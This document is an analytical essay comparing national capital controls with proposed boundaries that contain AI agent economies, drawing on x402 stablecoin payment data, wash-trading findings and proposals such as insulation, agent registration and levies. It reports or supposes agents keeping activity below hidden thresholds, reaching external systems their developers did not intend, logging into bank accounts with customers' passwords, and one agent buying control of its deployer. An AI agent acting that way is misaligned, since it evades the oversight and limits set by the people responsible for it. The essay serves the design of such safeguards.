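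*DeFiying gravity?* (Auer, Lewrick and Paulick, 2025) studied flows of two stablecoins, Tether and USD Coin, and two crypto-assets with floating prices, Bitcoin and Ether, among 184 countries from 2017 to mid-2024. When either country in a pair tightened its capital-flow rules, lending between banks in emerging economies fell by about 10%. Flows of USD Coin rose by about 5% and flows of Bitcoin by up to 25%, while flows of Tether and Ether did not change significantly. The increases suggest that some people were getting around the rules, but if dollar tokens were the main way to do so, the increase should have been clearest for Tether.

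Both BIS papers use a rough method to assign flows to countries. Data firms can tell which crypto exchange, a business where people trade tokens, controls a wallet, but not where the customer is. So the researchers divide each exchange's flows among countries in proportion to their share of visits to its website. If Nigerians and Germans each make a tenth of the visits, each country gets a tenth of the flows, even if the Nigerians send most of their tokens abroad and the Germans send none. This tends to hide differences between countries with and without controls. Software that disguises a visitor's location adds another error, and its use is probably most common where governments have banned the exchanges.

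How much stablecoins threaten a government's control of its money depends on how widely people adopt them. *The impact of stablecoins on the international monetary and financial system* (Aldasoro, Frost and Ito, 2026) describes one future in which stablecoins stay within crypto markets and do little harm, and another in which residents of developing countries switch to them rapidly and central banks lose much of their power. In a third, governments bring stablecoins into their domestic payment systems and keep their independence, but this takes a regulator with considerable skill and resources.

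### Bitcoin and China's controls

Bitcoin was the first crypto-asset that savers could use to get around capital controls. A mainland Chinese resident could buy it with yuan and sell it abroad for dollars, but she risked a fall in its price before she sold. A dollar stablecoin largely removes that risk. In the data that Auer and colleagues use, Bitcoin made up about 80% of cross-border crypto flows until mid-2019 and less than 25% by mid-2024, as stablecoins grew.

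In the main estimate for China, Hu, Lee and Putniņš (2023) attributed more than a quarter of the trading volume on Chinese Bitcoin exchanges to capital flight. They concluded that the people moving this money wanted to avoid limits on outflows rather than buy illegal goods. We can infer little from this about the share of Chinese savings that left the country. Von Luckner, Reinhart and Rogoff (2023) also found signs of capital flight on two exchanges where individuals trade Bitcoin directly with one another. Auer and colleagues cite both studies.

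China closed its domestic crypto exchanges in 2017 and declared crypto trading illegal in 2021. Auer and colleagues found that cross-border activity shifted from China towards India, Indonesia and Türkiye as the rules tightened. This is some evidence that a government can reduce crypto flows by acting at the conversion point. The fall in China's activity was probably smaller than measured, since Chinese users who disguised their location would have appeared in the data as residents of other countries.

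Findings differ on which asset people choose. Azar and colleagues found no rise in receipts of Wrapped Bitcoin, an Ethereum token that represents a bitcoin, during the crisis weeks they studied, and concluded that people under pressure want stablecoins in particular. Auer and colleagues, however, found the largest response to tighter controls in Bitcoin itself. The Wrapped Bitcoin result is weak evidence that savers avoid Bitcoin, because the test had about a fifteenth as many observations as the one on stablecoins and most Bitcoin moves on its own blockchain.

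### Freezing tokens and licensing exchanges

Stablecoins also give governments tools that cash and false invoices do not. The issuer can freeze tokens at a particular address even after selling them. BIS reports that issuers have done this in many cases, and that blockchain analysis firms have helped the police in prominent investigations. Every transfer also stays on a public ledger, which shows exactly how much moved, whereas a false invoice hides the value of the goods. The ledger usually doesn't identify who moved the money, as an invoice would, but a licensed exchange that checks its customers' identities can supply the name.

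A government needs the issuer's cooperation to freeze a stablecoin, and is unlikely to get it for enforcing capital controls. A dollar stablecoin issuer answers to the authorities where it operates and where it keeps its reserves, and those authorities don't usually treat moving savings out of Nigeria or Argentina as a crime. Keynes had the same problem with New York's banks. Cooperation against money laundering is much further advanced, but it would help a government enforce capital controls only when the money was also linked to crime.

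Some governments are moving towards rules that would let stablecoins circulate only between addresses with identified owners. These rules would restore much of the control that banks' checks provide, if issuers everywhere applied them. The BIS judges that barring domestic businesses from handling unapproved stablecoins limits evasion "to a degree", but expects such measures to remain imperfect because people can currently hold tokens in wallets they control themselves, with no company in between.

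There is little evidence on how much these tools reduce capital flight. Neither the BIS studies nor the New York Fed paper estimates the effect of freezing tokens. China's experience is the clearest case of a ban on exchanges. There is stronger evidence that controls still work on banks, and Hofmann and colleagues found only limited signs that savers in the region were replacing dollar deposits with stablecoins.

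## Where does the comparison with an AI agent economy hold, and where does it fail?

Savers in Nigeria and Argentina buy dollar stablecoins when their own currencies fall. AI agents spend dollar stablecoins too, on the only large agent payment system with public records. Those records show how much of an agent economy exists and whether anything separates it from the human one.

### How agents paid in 2026

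An agent can pay through its user's existing card or account. In the IMF note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe trials by Visa and Mastercard and a checkout inside OpenAI's ChatGPT that runs on the payment company Stripe. They call adoption early and limited. Private records mix these payments with ordinary purchases, so outsiders cannot count them.

The other way is x402, a standard that lets software pay for data or a web service with a stablecoin, without requiring anyone to approve each purchase. When a program asks for something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price. The program signs a permission to transfer that amount, and a company called a facilitator records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the fee.

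Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, the main blockchain for them, between September 2025 and June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. A rougher count on another blockchain, Solana, added $9.0 million. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain monitoring firm TRM Labs, found a similar total of $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025.

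Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a far larger figure for August 2026 alone. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted every payment of the same technical form, and almost all the money went through one bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Ling and colleagues counted only payments sent by known x402 facilitators. Without that restriction, their total for Base would have been $772 million.

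Even the smaller totals consist mostly of money circulating among wallets that appear to be linked. Ling and colleagues found that 21% of the payments on Base went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of wallets that shared a source of funds or showed other signs of a link. In one group, a funder spread $10,000 over 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a central wallet. That wallet took in about $416,000 and sent 98% of it back to the funder.

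Operators have a reason to do this, because people in the industry treat the number of payments as proof of adoption, and some rewards depend on it. The payments also cost them almost nothing, since facilitators cover the fees. Turkish firms in the 1980s had a similar reason to declare exports that never took place, because they could collect tax rebates on them.

To estimate how much of the rest came from agents, Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. By a generous test, which counted any payer making small payments of varying size, agents accounted for 7.5% of that, or about $1.9 million. By a strict test, which also required the pattern to last for months and the payer to have registered as an agent or used several sellers, they accounted for 0.6%, or about $150,000. Both tests treat an address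 that always pays the same price as an ordinary script, so they may miss agents that do a single job. Hodge puts agents' spending through x402 in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. TRM Labs sells monitoring, so it has an interest in calling for more of it, but no obvious interest in making the market look small.

These figures show no separate agent currency. Hodge's count covered payments in any token, and 99.6% of the value was in the stablecoin USD Coin (USDC). Nobody enforces a boundary around the agent economy either. A seller who receives USDC can exchange it for dollars like any other holder, and the existing limits, such as a cap on what one agent may spend, apply to individual payers. So far the agent economy is tiny, but it is spontaneous and permeable, as Tomašev and colleagues forecast in "Virtual Agent Economies".

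### Two later versions of the proposal

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) builds on "Virtual Agent Economies", which was published three months earlier, and shares four of its seven authors. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first appear as a group of specialised agents buying one another's services, with no single agent having all the abilities. Testing each agent separately would not reveal what the group could do, so the paper calls for safeguards in the market where the agents meet.

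One of these safeguards is insulation, which would separate the agent market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check code, payments and messages before they took effect outside the market. Insulation would therefore restrict much more than an agent currency, which restricts only money.

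They then describe a "leakage problem". An agent market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so could also let a dangerous capability out or spread a failure. They use "leakage" more broadly than economists do, to include harm that passes through permitted channels, such as a normal-looking payment for laboratory supplies that is one step in a dangerous plan. They expect that agents could overwhelm or manipulate human checkers, and recommend starting with narrow, controllable uses.

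Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* divides the boundary into six "gates", each of which regulators could open, close or make conditional. The table pairs each gate with its closest equivalent in the history of capital controls.

| Gate | What it governs | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Who can own things, sign contracts and be liable | Rules on who counts as a resident |
| Financial | Bank accounts, payment systems, trading and credit | Exchange controls and capital controls |
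| Digital | Platforms, data services and networks | None |
| Physical | Robots, transport and other action in the physical world | None |
| Resource | Energy and computing power | Import licences |
| Labour | Whether agents may offer services and take on work | None (immigration rules come closer) |

Donnat puts the legal gate first because the other gates must apply to someone. A rule on lending to agents, for example, has little effect until the law settles whether an agent can owe money. Similarly, British law had to define a resident before the Bank of England could use exchange controls to restrict what residents bought.

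Whether it is safe to open one gate depends on which others are open. In Donnat's most extreme example, a company gives an agent a profit target and lets it create and direct other agents, with the legal, financial and resource gates all open. The agent multiplies its earnings, borrows against them and buys a majority stake in the company that deployed it. Donnat acknowledges that this scenario leaves out the disclosure rules that would normally alert regulators. Denying credit at the financial gate to agents that can create others would be enough to stop this sequence.

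Most of the record of capital controls therefore applies to only one of the six gates. It can help predict what happens when someone limits agents' money, but it is of little use in deciding whether agents should control machinery or read private databases.

### Where an agent economy resembles a country

Any rule that keeps prices different on the two sides of a boundary gives people a reason to trade across it. Suppose an operator gives every user 100 credits a month, enough to buy computing time that costs $50 elsewhere, and forbids users to sell them. If a company that wants more than its share pays $30 for the credits of a user who needs no computing time, the company saves $20. To disguise the sale, the user's agent pays the company's agent 100 credits for a market summary that nobody wanted, while the company sends the user $30 by bank transfer outside the market. Underground brokers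 in Shenzhen and Hong Kong similarly match a payment on one side of the border with a payment on the other.

This likeness is an inference, since no agent currency restricts exchange yet and nobody has observed such a spread. The closest evidence is the circular trade on Base, where operators faked millions of payments once a higher payment count benefited them.

Useful trade can also hide transfers in both cases. In the earlier model of disguised trade, the amount a firm hides rises with its honest business. If a company's agents bought a million data queries a day, each worth one cent, the company could move $1,000 a day by overpaying a tenth of a cent on each, and no single payment would look odd. Hodge argues that checks designed for people's payments do not work on agents' payments, which fall below nearly every limit on value and exceed nearly every limit on number.

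Agent economies also have the problem Keynes faced in controlling both ends of a payment, because no single party decides how open the boundary is. Donnat shows how the boundary could open by accident. A trading firm gives its agent more freedom to keep up with competitors, while human signatories and the clearing houses' rules still limit what the agent can do. Later, regulators let software make binding commitments through a special kind of company, and the clearing houses start accepting the agent's trades directly. Each decision is reasonable, but together they let the agent run up obligations to firms that may not know they are dealing with an agent.

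Business can also move somewhere with fewer rules, as dollar lending moved to London in the 1960s. Tomašev and colleagues say international agreements should leave no safe havens for misaligned agents, though they do not settle whether agent markets would be national or international. Moving would probably be easier than it was for New York's banks. Anyone can set up as an x402 facilitator, and there is no official register, so Ling and colleagues compiled their list of 30 from two unofficial ones. For now, though, one facilitator handles 64% of the payments on Base, and a single company, Circle, issues nearly all the money used. Those two could apply a rule to most x402 payments now, but they could not stop customers from moving elsewhere.

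### What an operator could do that a government could not

An operator can record every transaction inside its market. A shared ledger records both sides of a payment in one entry, which avoids the freight, transit and timing errors that distort mirror statistics. Ling and colleagues used the ledger to show that four groups of wallets had moved $779,489 among themselves and that none of it had left, which a customs service could not have established from invoices.

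A complete record of payments doesn't show who controls the wallets. On Base, 15% of the payments, making up 29% of the value, went to recipients outside any group that Ling and colleagues could identify. Some of these may be independent sellers, and others may belong to the payer under another address. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to services listed in the main public catalogue, but their upper bound for genuine trade is $20.3 million. "Distributional AGI Safety" proposes tying every agent to a verified legal owner before it can enter the market. Public registers of agents already exist, but Hodge found that registration is voluntary and most participants haven't registered. Compulsory registration would show a market's operator who owned each agent, but not what the owners paid one another outside the market.

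An operator can also build its rules into the payment system, which blocks forbidden payments before any money moves. British officials, by contrast, matched importers' forms with customs records after the money had gone. Davidovic and Tourpe describe a design in which an AI model chooses what to buy, a separate program with fixed rules approves or rejects the payment, and the ordinary banking or card system carries it out. Under a Google standard called AP2, a user signs a digital mandate that sets the limits in advance. If the mandate allows up to $200 for a hotel in Lisbon in the first week of May, the program will reject a $250 room, whatever reason the agent gives.

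Fixed rules of this kind can check a payment's amount, recipient and date, but not whether a market summary was worth the 100 credits paid for it. A bank clerk has the same problem with a false invoice. The rules also don't cover payments made through other systems.

The strongest advantage is timing. Iceland needed more than eight years to remove its controls, largely because foreigners already held krónur they wanted to sell, whereas almost nobody holds money that a new agent boundary would trap. Donnat warns that this chance will not last, because companies are already building products and habits around open access, and changing them will become expensive. But the market's small size also makes it hard to argue for acting now. Its measured spending would not cover the wages of two or three people, so companies have little reason to accept restrictions for its sake. Card payments by agents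 may be much larger, but outsiders cannot count them.

### What would be harder than for a country

A customs officer who doubts an invoice can inspect the goods. Agents mostly buy services, such as data, analysis and the use of AI models, which don't pass through customs. An inspector could check the price of a standard data query by buying one, but not the price of an analysis written for a single customer.

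Information can also carry value across the boundary without any payment. Suppose an agent learns inside the market that a supplier is about to fail and tells its owner, who sells the supplier's shares that afternoon. The owner has made money in the human economy without any credits passing through a conversion point.

Every agent also has an owner on the human side, who already has a bank account there and can settle privately with other owners. An agent economy therefore has no equivalent of the households that China's controls restrict most, which have savings but no business partner abroad. In one respect this helps enforcement, because a court can fine the person or company that owns an agent, whereas Chinese officials have less power over a broker's partner abroad.

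Agents may lower the cost of finding loopholes. Start-up costs seem to have kept many Chinese firms out of fake resales until the interest gap was wide. Once one agent has found a loophole, its owner can give the method to thousands of copies at almost no cost. "Distributional AGI Safety" expects advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold and suggests hiding the thresholds from them. Nobody has measured how often agents evade rules about money. In 2026 tests, AI agents reached external computer systems that their developers had not meant them to reach. This is evidence that agents can find ways through a boundary, though a computer network is a different kind of boundary from a payment rule. Operators could also use agents to look for the loopholes first.

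The hardest problem may be deciding which payments the boundary applies to. A country can define its residents by where they live, but an agent boundary has to sort payments by who or what decided to make them. A scheduled script and an agent leave the same record on a blockchain, and the two tests Hodge used gave results that differed by a factor of twelve. If the rules covered only agents, owners would have reason to describe their agents as scripts. They could also approve every purchase their agents propose without reading it, and call the payments their own.

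### Do the two kinds of boundary have the same purpose?

A government that restricts capital to defend its currency cares about the total amount of money that moves, so a control that stops most of the money is useful even if the rest leaks out, as it did in China.

Stopping a financial crisis from spreading is a similar aim, and a leaky boundary would still help because the damage depends partly on how much gets through. If panicking agents try to sell $10 billion of assets for dollars and the boundary lets through $1 billion, human markets have to absorb only a tenth of the selling.

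Capital controls are a weaker precedent for preventing harmful actions, because the damage may be unrelated to the amount of money involved. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers might need only a few dollars of computing time, so a limit that stops 99% of the money leaving an agent market might not stop the attack. Even the capital controls that economists count as successes let some value through.

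Speed matters more in an agent economy. Delaying each payment by an hour would have made no difference to the capital flight from China, which lasted more than two years, but it could matter a great deal in a crash among agents that lasts minutes.

Losses can also spread beyond an agent economy even if no money leaves it. A pension fund with shares in a company that earns its income from agent markets would lose money if those markets collapsed. Foreigners lost money in the same way when the króna collapsed, although Iceland's controls kept their krónur in the country. Tomašev and colleagues note that insulation depends on how much economic activity passes through the sandbox. If agents came to handle most of a country's business, little would be left outside for the boundary to protect.

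### Why wouldn't agents simply use dollars?

People in a country with capital controls have to use the local currency for much of their lives, since their wages, taxes and shopping are all in it. An agent has no such need, which is a serious objection to the whole proposal to limit value flows between agent economies and human markets. If an agent's owner can choose between dollars that buy anything and credits that are hard to exchange, the owner will choose dollars.

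An agent currency can overcome this only if it buys something that dollars do not. Foreigners accepted South Africa's financial rand despite its discount because sellers had no better way to get their money out and buyers got assets cheaply. A company or public body with a large stock of computing power could likewise reserve some of it for holders of the agent currency. "Virtual Agent Economies" similarly proposes that agents bid for shared resources. Such a currency could work for those resources, but agents would still pay for flights and hotel rooms in dollars.

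A boundary could also work without a separate currency. Banks, card networks and stablecoin issuers could limit what agents do with ordinary money, much as China limits each person's currency exchange to $50,000 a year. With no exchange between two currencies to police, the rules would have to apply to each payment, and it would be even more important to know which payments came from agents. This approach would also lose part of the protection the DeepMind researchers wanted. Agents trading in dollars would affect dollar prices directly, and a limit on each agent's spending would not stop thousands of them from selling the same asset at once.

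The objection is therefore strongest against a currency that people don't have to use. Governments could require agents to use one, or the few companies that now handle most agent payments could agree to adopt one. Either would take the kind of cooperation that Keynes asked for and New York's bankers resisted, and any company that stayed out could offer agents the convenience of dollars.

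## What would a controlled boundary for AI agents look like if it were built on this record?

Suppose several large cloud companies agree to sell part of their computing power only for an agent currency, which gives agents a reason to hold it. An operator sells the currency for a dollar a unit, buys it back for dollars and runs the market where agents trade it. The operator would face most of the same choices as a finance ministry imposing exchange controls, and countries have already tried many of the options.

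### Which flow to limit

Which flows to restrict depends on what the boundary is for. An operator that wants to keep a crisis among agents from spreading should worry about owners rushing to turn credits into dollars. One that wants every user to start with an equal budget should worry about rich users buying extra credits, a flow in the other direction.

Chile's experience suggests controlling inflows even when the concern is outflows. Its deposit requirement made short-term lending expensive, so lenders had less money to withdraw at short notice. The operator could copy this by charging owners who buy credits and cash them in within days.

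None of this helps much against agents that do harm by buying things. Peter Denton, the Bank of England official who wrote the Bank Underground post, worries that an agent with money could hire people for tasks it cannot do itself, buy computing power to copy itself, or advertise to change what people think about AI. These are all payments for services. Governments with capital controls have usually let such payments through and restricted the rest, so their record offers little guidance on how to pick out the dangerous ones.

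Donnat offers a way to apply the old division between current and capital payments to agents. Under one of her sample rules, an agent that can create or direct other agents could make ordinary payments, but could borrow or buy shares only if a verified human also signed. The operator would need to know what each agent can do, and Donnat warns that agents may misrepresent this. She leaves enforcement as an open problem.

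### Where the conversion points are

Britain could run exchange control through its commercial banks because almost anyone who wanted dollars had to go to one. Denton thinks agents also depend on intermediaries for now. Card networks, banks and payment companies handle most purchases, and an agent that holds crypto-assets still needs an exchange to turn them into ordinary money.

In the August 2026 essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson of Harvard extend this to currencies that agents might create for themselves. They point out that agents need computing power, hardware and energy, which people sell for human money. A hidden agent currency is worthless to its holder unless it converts into those things at some rate. The sellers of computing power are therefore a conversion point, in addition to the operator's own exchange desk.

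Agents can also cross the boundary by posing as their owners. In October 2026 several large US banks were blocking outside agents that logged in with customers' passwords, which the customers had given them, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot these agents, though banks cannot count the ones they fail to detect. Some agents had also contacted call centres, according to an Axios report cited in IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

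Chinese families got around the limit on buying foreign currency by pooling their $50,000 allowances. SAFE could suspend the allowance of anyone who lent it, and the number of relatives limited how much a family could pool. But an owner can quickly make a thousand copies of an agent, so a cap per agent would barely limit the owner's total. The operator would have to set caps per owner, which would again require finding out who the owner is.

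### Levy or limit

Venezuela's experience is the best argument for a levy over individual approvals, because each approval to buy dollars was valuable enough to be worth a bribe. Malaysia moved from a ban to a levy within months.

But a levy works least well in a run, when the operator needs it most. If owners expect credits to lose 30% of their value by evening, a 5% charge for leaving won't stop them. Malaysia and Iceland used outright bans against their runs. An operator could charge a levy on ordinary days and switch to a limit in a panic, perhaps an hour's delay on large conversions. It could also stop buying back credits and let departing owners sell only to incoming ones, as South Africa did with the financial rand. This would protect the operator's dollars, but the price of credits could fall far and fast, and a firm that held many of them would have to report the loss even if it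 didn't sell.

The levy could be a small fee on every agent transaction, as Broughel suggests in a response to Cowen and Pearson on his Substack. He compares agents to spammers, who send ten million emails because each one is free. He says a penny per message would have ended spam but nobody could collect it, whereas agents' payments already pass through companies that send bills.

A one-cent fee would add about 3% to the average x402 payment of 32 cents. The group that faked 31.6 million payments on Base with a starting fund of $10,000 would have owed $316,000 in fees. But one cent is negligible on a $10,000 transfer, so a flat fee would deter floods of tiny payments, while limiting capital flight would require a percentage levy.

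### Services sold across the boundary

Agents have to buy things from people, so the operator would exempt those purchases from the levy, much as Malaysia and Iceland left trade payments unrestricted. The obvious way to evade the levy would then be to disguise other transfers as exempt purchases, especially of services with no standard price, much as people in China used fake resales to get around controls.

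When a service has a public price, such as an hour of computing power or a hotel room, the operator can automatically exempt the payment from the levy up to that price. For work done to order, the operator can charge the levy and refund it once the seller shows what she delivered. The IMF's lawyers accepted document checks of this kind on trade payments as long as they caused no undue delay.

The documents may be weaker evidence than they used to be. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that payment law usually relies on the account holder's instruction for each payment, while an agent acts under a broad mandate, which shows that it had permission to spend but not that anyone thought the work was worth the price.

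Small sellers would also pay more than their share, as they did under exchange controls. A translator who earns $200 from an agent would have to prove she did the work to get back $10, and she might reasonably not bother. The operator could exempt payments below, say, $500, but Chile had to halve its exemption for small loans within three months, and agents can split a large payment into small ones at no cost.

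### What a 5% levy would leak

In the earlier model of disguised trade, a firm disguises an amount m = sT/c, where s is the spread, T is honest trade and c is the strictness of enforcement. The formula also applies to the whole market if every firm faces the same s and c. Suppose the operator charges a 5% levy on converting credits into dollars but exempts services bought from outside people and businesses. Those purchases total $40 million a month, and c is 0.5. Owners who want to avoid the levy overpay for services, and the sellers pass the difference back to them.

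| Levy | Honest service trade per month | Strictness, c | Disguised flow per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 million | 0.5 | $4 million |
| 10% | $40 million | 0.5 | $8 million |
| 5% | $120 million | 0.5 | $12 million |
| 5% | $40 million | 1 | $2 million |

At the original settings, owners avoid $200,000 a month in levies and keep half of that after costs. Attracting more honest trade would by itself let more money out, even though the disguised share would stay at a tenth.

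Stricter audits would halve the disguised flow, but they may not be worth the money. They would remove $2 million of it, on which the operator would collect at most $100,000. If the extra checks cost honest buyers 1% of what they spend, that comes to $400,000 a month. The operator should impose that cost only if it cares about stopping the $2 million flow itself, for example because the same route would carry far more in a crisis.

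The value of c is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The Hong Kong estimates for December 2015 imply a value of roughly 0.07, the only figure here drawn from real trade. That value would put the disguised flow at about $29 million, nearly three-quarters of honest trade, which is far larger than the small evasions the model can describe.

The example also leaves out owners who settle with each other privately, which needs no service payment. It assumes an unlimited supply of money to move out, although a firm can disguise only what it has. It gives every firm the same costs and ignores the cost of starting. It also keeps c constant, but if agents learn which false descriptions pass an audit and share them, c will fall month by month even if the operator's rules stay the same.

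### Who enforces it on the human side

Denton would leave enforcement to existing institutions, much as Britain left most of its checking to commercial banks. He suggests that a central bank could hold emergency powers where financial stability is at stake, consumer regulators could run the register of agents' wallets, and the industry could set technical standards. He mentions a new authority for agents as an alternative.

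Some financial firms have already set limits of their own. Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make payments there, though customers can let approved services read their data. Charles Schwab, a large US broker, is building connections through which agents can see balances and do research but cannot move money. Schwab's chief executive said it blocks log-in attempts from major agents in the "tens and twenties" a week, IBTimes UK reports. Private firms chose these limits, which restrict outflows but let information through.

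The banks chose it mainly to protect themselves and their customers. Nobody has settled who would bear the loss if an agent made a transfer its owner never intended, and Gulf News found no confirmed report of a customer losing money. Banks expect more of this work. *"Know your agent"* (Gordon, 2026) quotes a warning to that effect from the president of Ant Digital Technologies, the enterprise arm of the Chinese payments group Ant. Bank rules of this kind also don't cover agents that pay with stablecoins, and they may push some owners toward stablecoins.

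Relying on banks also carries a political risk. Under Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department began in 2013 and ended in 2017, officials pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. Broughel blames the choice of targets, not the technique, and would allow enforcement through intermediaries if the rule were adopted openly through the law and covered only conduct that nobody defends. De Gregorio and colleagues' preference for neutral rules supports a similar conclusion. That is a reason not to let the operator approve conversions one by one, since the cloud companies behind it would have customers they favour.

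### Which numbers to watch

Economists judged China's controls partly by the gap between two prices of the renminbi, and the operator could track a similar gap in the price of credits. Under a 10% levy, an owner who cashes in a credit gets 90 cents, while a newcomer pays a dollar for one, so both gain by trading privately at any price in between. If private buyers pay 98 cents, the levy effectively costs sellers 2% instead of 10%.

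The price could also sit at 98 cents because hardly anyone wants to leave. The renminbi's narrow gap in 2017 was hard to interpret for the same reason. So the operator also needs a measure of quantity. The best candidate is whether payments for made-to-order services rise when the levy rises, since honest demand for translations should not depend on the levy. Davidovic and Tourpe worry about agents that share the same model and act in step, so the operator could also track the share of a day's conversion requests that arrive within the same few minutes.

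An operator that publishes measurements of its own boundary will be tempted to improve the measurements instead of the boundary. For example, it could buy credits privately, as Chinese state banks bought renminbi in Hong Kong. Someone else should therefore take the measurements.

### Tightening, loosening and ending the rules

Brazil could introduce its tax overnight, while its market was closed, but agent markets don't close. If the operator announces that the levy will jump from 5% to 20% once owners have withdrawn $10 million in an hour, sensible owners will leave when the total nears $10 million. Keeping the trigger secret avoids that, but it gives the operator the kind of discretion that Broughel and De Gregorio distrust. A levy that rises steadily with the hour's outflow removes the sudden jump, but it still rewards owners who leave early.

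Davidovic and Tourpe discuss the extreme case, a "kill switch" that stops all agents' payments. They want graduated steps and control spread across the payment system, because a single switch can fail or let an attacker shut everyone out. Requiring human approval for large payments could also spread a cash shortage in a crisis, since a firm whose $5 million payment waits two hours for a signature may be unable to pay someone else in the meantime.

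Denton calls controls on agents' payments reversible, since officials could scale them back if the fears proved overstated. Britain's exchange control, introduced in wartime, lasted forty years, which makes this less reassuring. Donnat worries instead that openness will be hard to reverse.

An expiry date would help with the first danger. The rules could lapse after two years unless the operator published evidence that they still had an effect, which Britain never had to do for its controls. Iceland's long exit suggests that an operator should also avoid trapping a large stock of money. If owners can always sell their credits to newcomers at some price, less money will be waiting to leave when the rules end. Donnat's worry is a reason to start with tighter rules than seem necessary, and the expiry date makes that tolerable.

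### What others have proposed

The three most detailed public proposals on agents' money would all put conditions on agents' use of ordinary money, and none includes a separate currency. This makes them closer to China's limits on individuals than to the sandbox that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

| Proposal | Main tools | Who would apply them | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Underground | Registering agents' wallets, caps on amount or purpose, flagging unusual payments, power to cut off access | Central bank, consumer regulators or a new authority | How to tell an agent's payment from its owner's |
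| Davidovic and Tourpe | Identities that tie agents to legal entities, human approval above a threshold, graduated shutdown, supervised testing | Payment firms and their regulators | Who pays when an agent misreads its mandate |
| Cowen and Pearson | Registration, and capital that a court can seize | Sellers of computing power and others who deal with agents | Agents that can do without lawful suppliers |

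Denton describes the result as a two-tier financial system in which people keep their present freedom and agents face limits. He thinks enforcement need not be perfect if it makes unwanted behaviour costly enough, citing anti-money-laundering rules as a model. This argument works better for containing a crisis than for stopping a single dangerous purchase. Davidovic and Tourpe are more cautious and say that their note does not prescribe policy. Their suggestions assume that a regulated company in the chain can check an identity or stop a payment.

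### Capital for agents that nobody owns

Cowen and Pearson begin with the agents that a register would miss. They call an agent "untethered" when no one can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. Its owner may have died, released it on purpose or hidden behind a shell company. Because there is then nobody to fine, they ask whether the law should require the agent itself to hold money it could lose, as regulators require banks to hold capital so that banks bear more of their own losses. They call this an exploratory test and do not recommend it.

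Requiring an agent to post capital resembles Chile's deposit, since both make an outsider leave money with the authorities to enter. Chile returned the money after a year whatever the investor had done, but an agent would forfeit its capital for doing harm.

Taking an agent's money as punishment works only if the agent still exists when the punishment comes, wants money, and keeps it where a court can reach it. Cowen and Pearson expect most agents to want money, because every agent has to buy computing power. They are less sure about the other two conditions. The same model can run under many names, so a court might empty one account while whatever made the decision keeps operating under another. The law would reach agents through those who deal with them. A seller of computing power, for example, might have to turn away unregistered agents or share liability for what they do.

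The right amount of capital is hard to set. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed that the threat of damages deters someone only up to the value of what a court can take. Suppose an agent can gain $5,000 from a fraud, put the money out of the court's reach, and has an even chance of being caught. If it has posted $1,000 in capital, it expects to lose $500, so the fraud pays. To make the fraud unprofitable, the requirement would have to exceed $10,000. But a high requirement drives business away, as America's tax on foreign bonds drove it to London. Cowen and Pearson make the same point about banks losing business to less regulated lenders. They suggest compulsory insurance as an alternative, like that for motorists, though an agent that can take a new identity can also leave its claims history behind.

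The order of steps is also awkward because an agent must post capital before it can register. Unless someone lends it the money, the agent must have earned it outside the system, so the scheme depends on a working unregistered economy of the kind it aims to discourage.

Broughel finds a central tension in the essay, because a rule needs someone to obey it and an untethered agent by definition has nobody behind it. In practice, the requirement falls on the companies the agent deals with, so it can govern only agents that depend on them. He concludes that fully untethered agents, if they become common, will mostly be out of reach. He doesn't see evasion as a reason to give up, since nobody has abandoned the rules that make banks identify their customers just because some people use false identities and shell companies.

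Cowen and Pearson do not appear to have replied, but their essay already concedes much of this. They write that registration would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with", and that an agent could pay a person to open an account for it. They argue that every company that refuses unregistered agents still makes it more expensive to stay unregistered. The history of capital controls gives this some support. China's controls held back households far more than trading firms, because households had no partner on the other side. But an agent that can hire a partner is in the same position as the trading firms.

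### A trial that could fail

Nobody has measured leakage from an agent market with a controlled boundary. An operator could do so before much money was at stake, during the supervised tests of agent payments that Davidovic and Tourpe recommend regulators allow before full launch.

The trial should use separate markets, each with its own credits and its own firms. If firms in one market paid different levies, those with a high levy would cash out through those with a low one. Changing everyone's levy from week to week would also fail, because owners would hold their credits until a week with a low levy, as importers time their payments around a devaluation. The operator could run twelve markets, randomly assign four to no levy, four to a 5% levy and four to a 10% levy, and double the audits in half the markets in each group.

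Suppose honest service purchases total $1 million a month in each market. Owners openly cash out $600,000 in the markets without a levy and $400,000 in the 5% markets, an apparent reduction of $200,000. If service payments are $100,000 higher in the 5% markets, as the model predicts at c = 0.5, half the reduction may be cash-outs relabelled as service payments. Some owners may instead have responded to the levy by buying more real services, so independent experts would have to price a random sample of the services. To catch private swaps, the operator could hire strangers to offer dollars for credits and record the price at which owners accept.

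The clearest evidence against the design would be that the same total value left every market whatever the levy, because the boundary would then have changed only what the payments were called. A continuing rise in disguised flow over the months, with the levy and audits unchanged, would also count against the design, since it would mean that owners or their agents were learning faster than the auditors. A steady leak of a tenth of honest trade need not count against a boundary meant to contain a crisis, but it would disqualify one meant to keep money from a dangerous buyer.

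The operator should also stage a panic, with the participants' consent. It could announce in half the markets that credits will buy a third less computing power from next week, and impose an hour's delay on large conversions in some of those markets. If the markets with the delay lost as many dollars by the end of the day as those that got the announcement without it, the delay would only have postponed the run.

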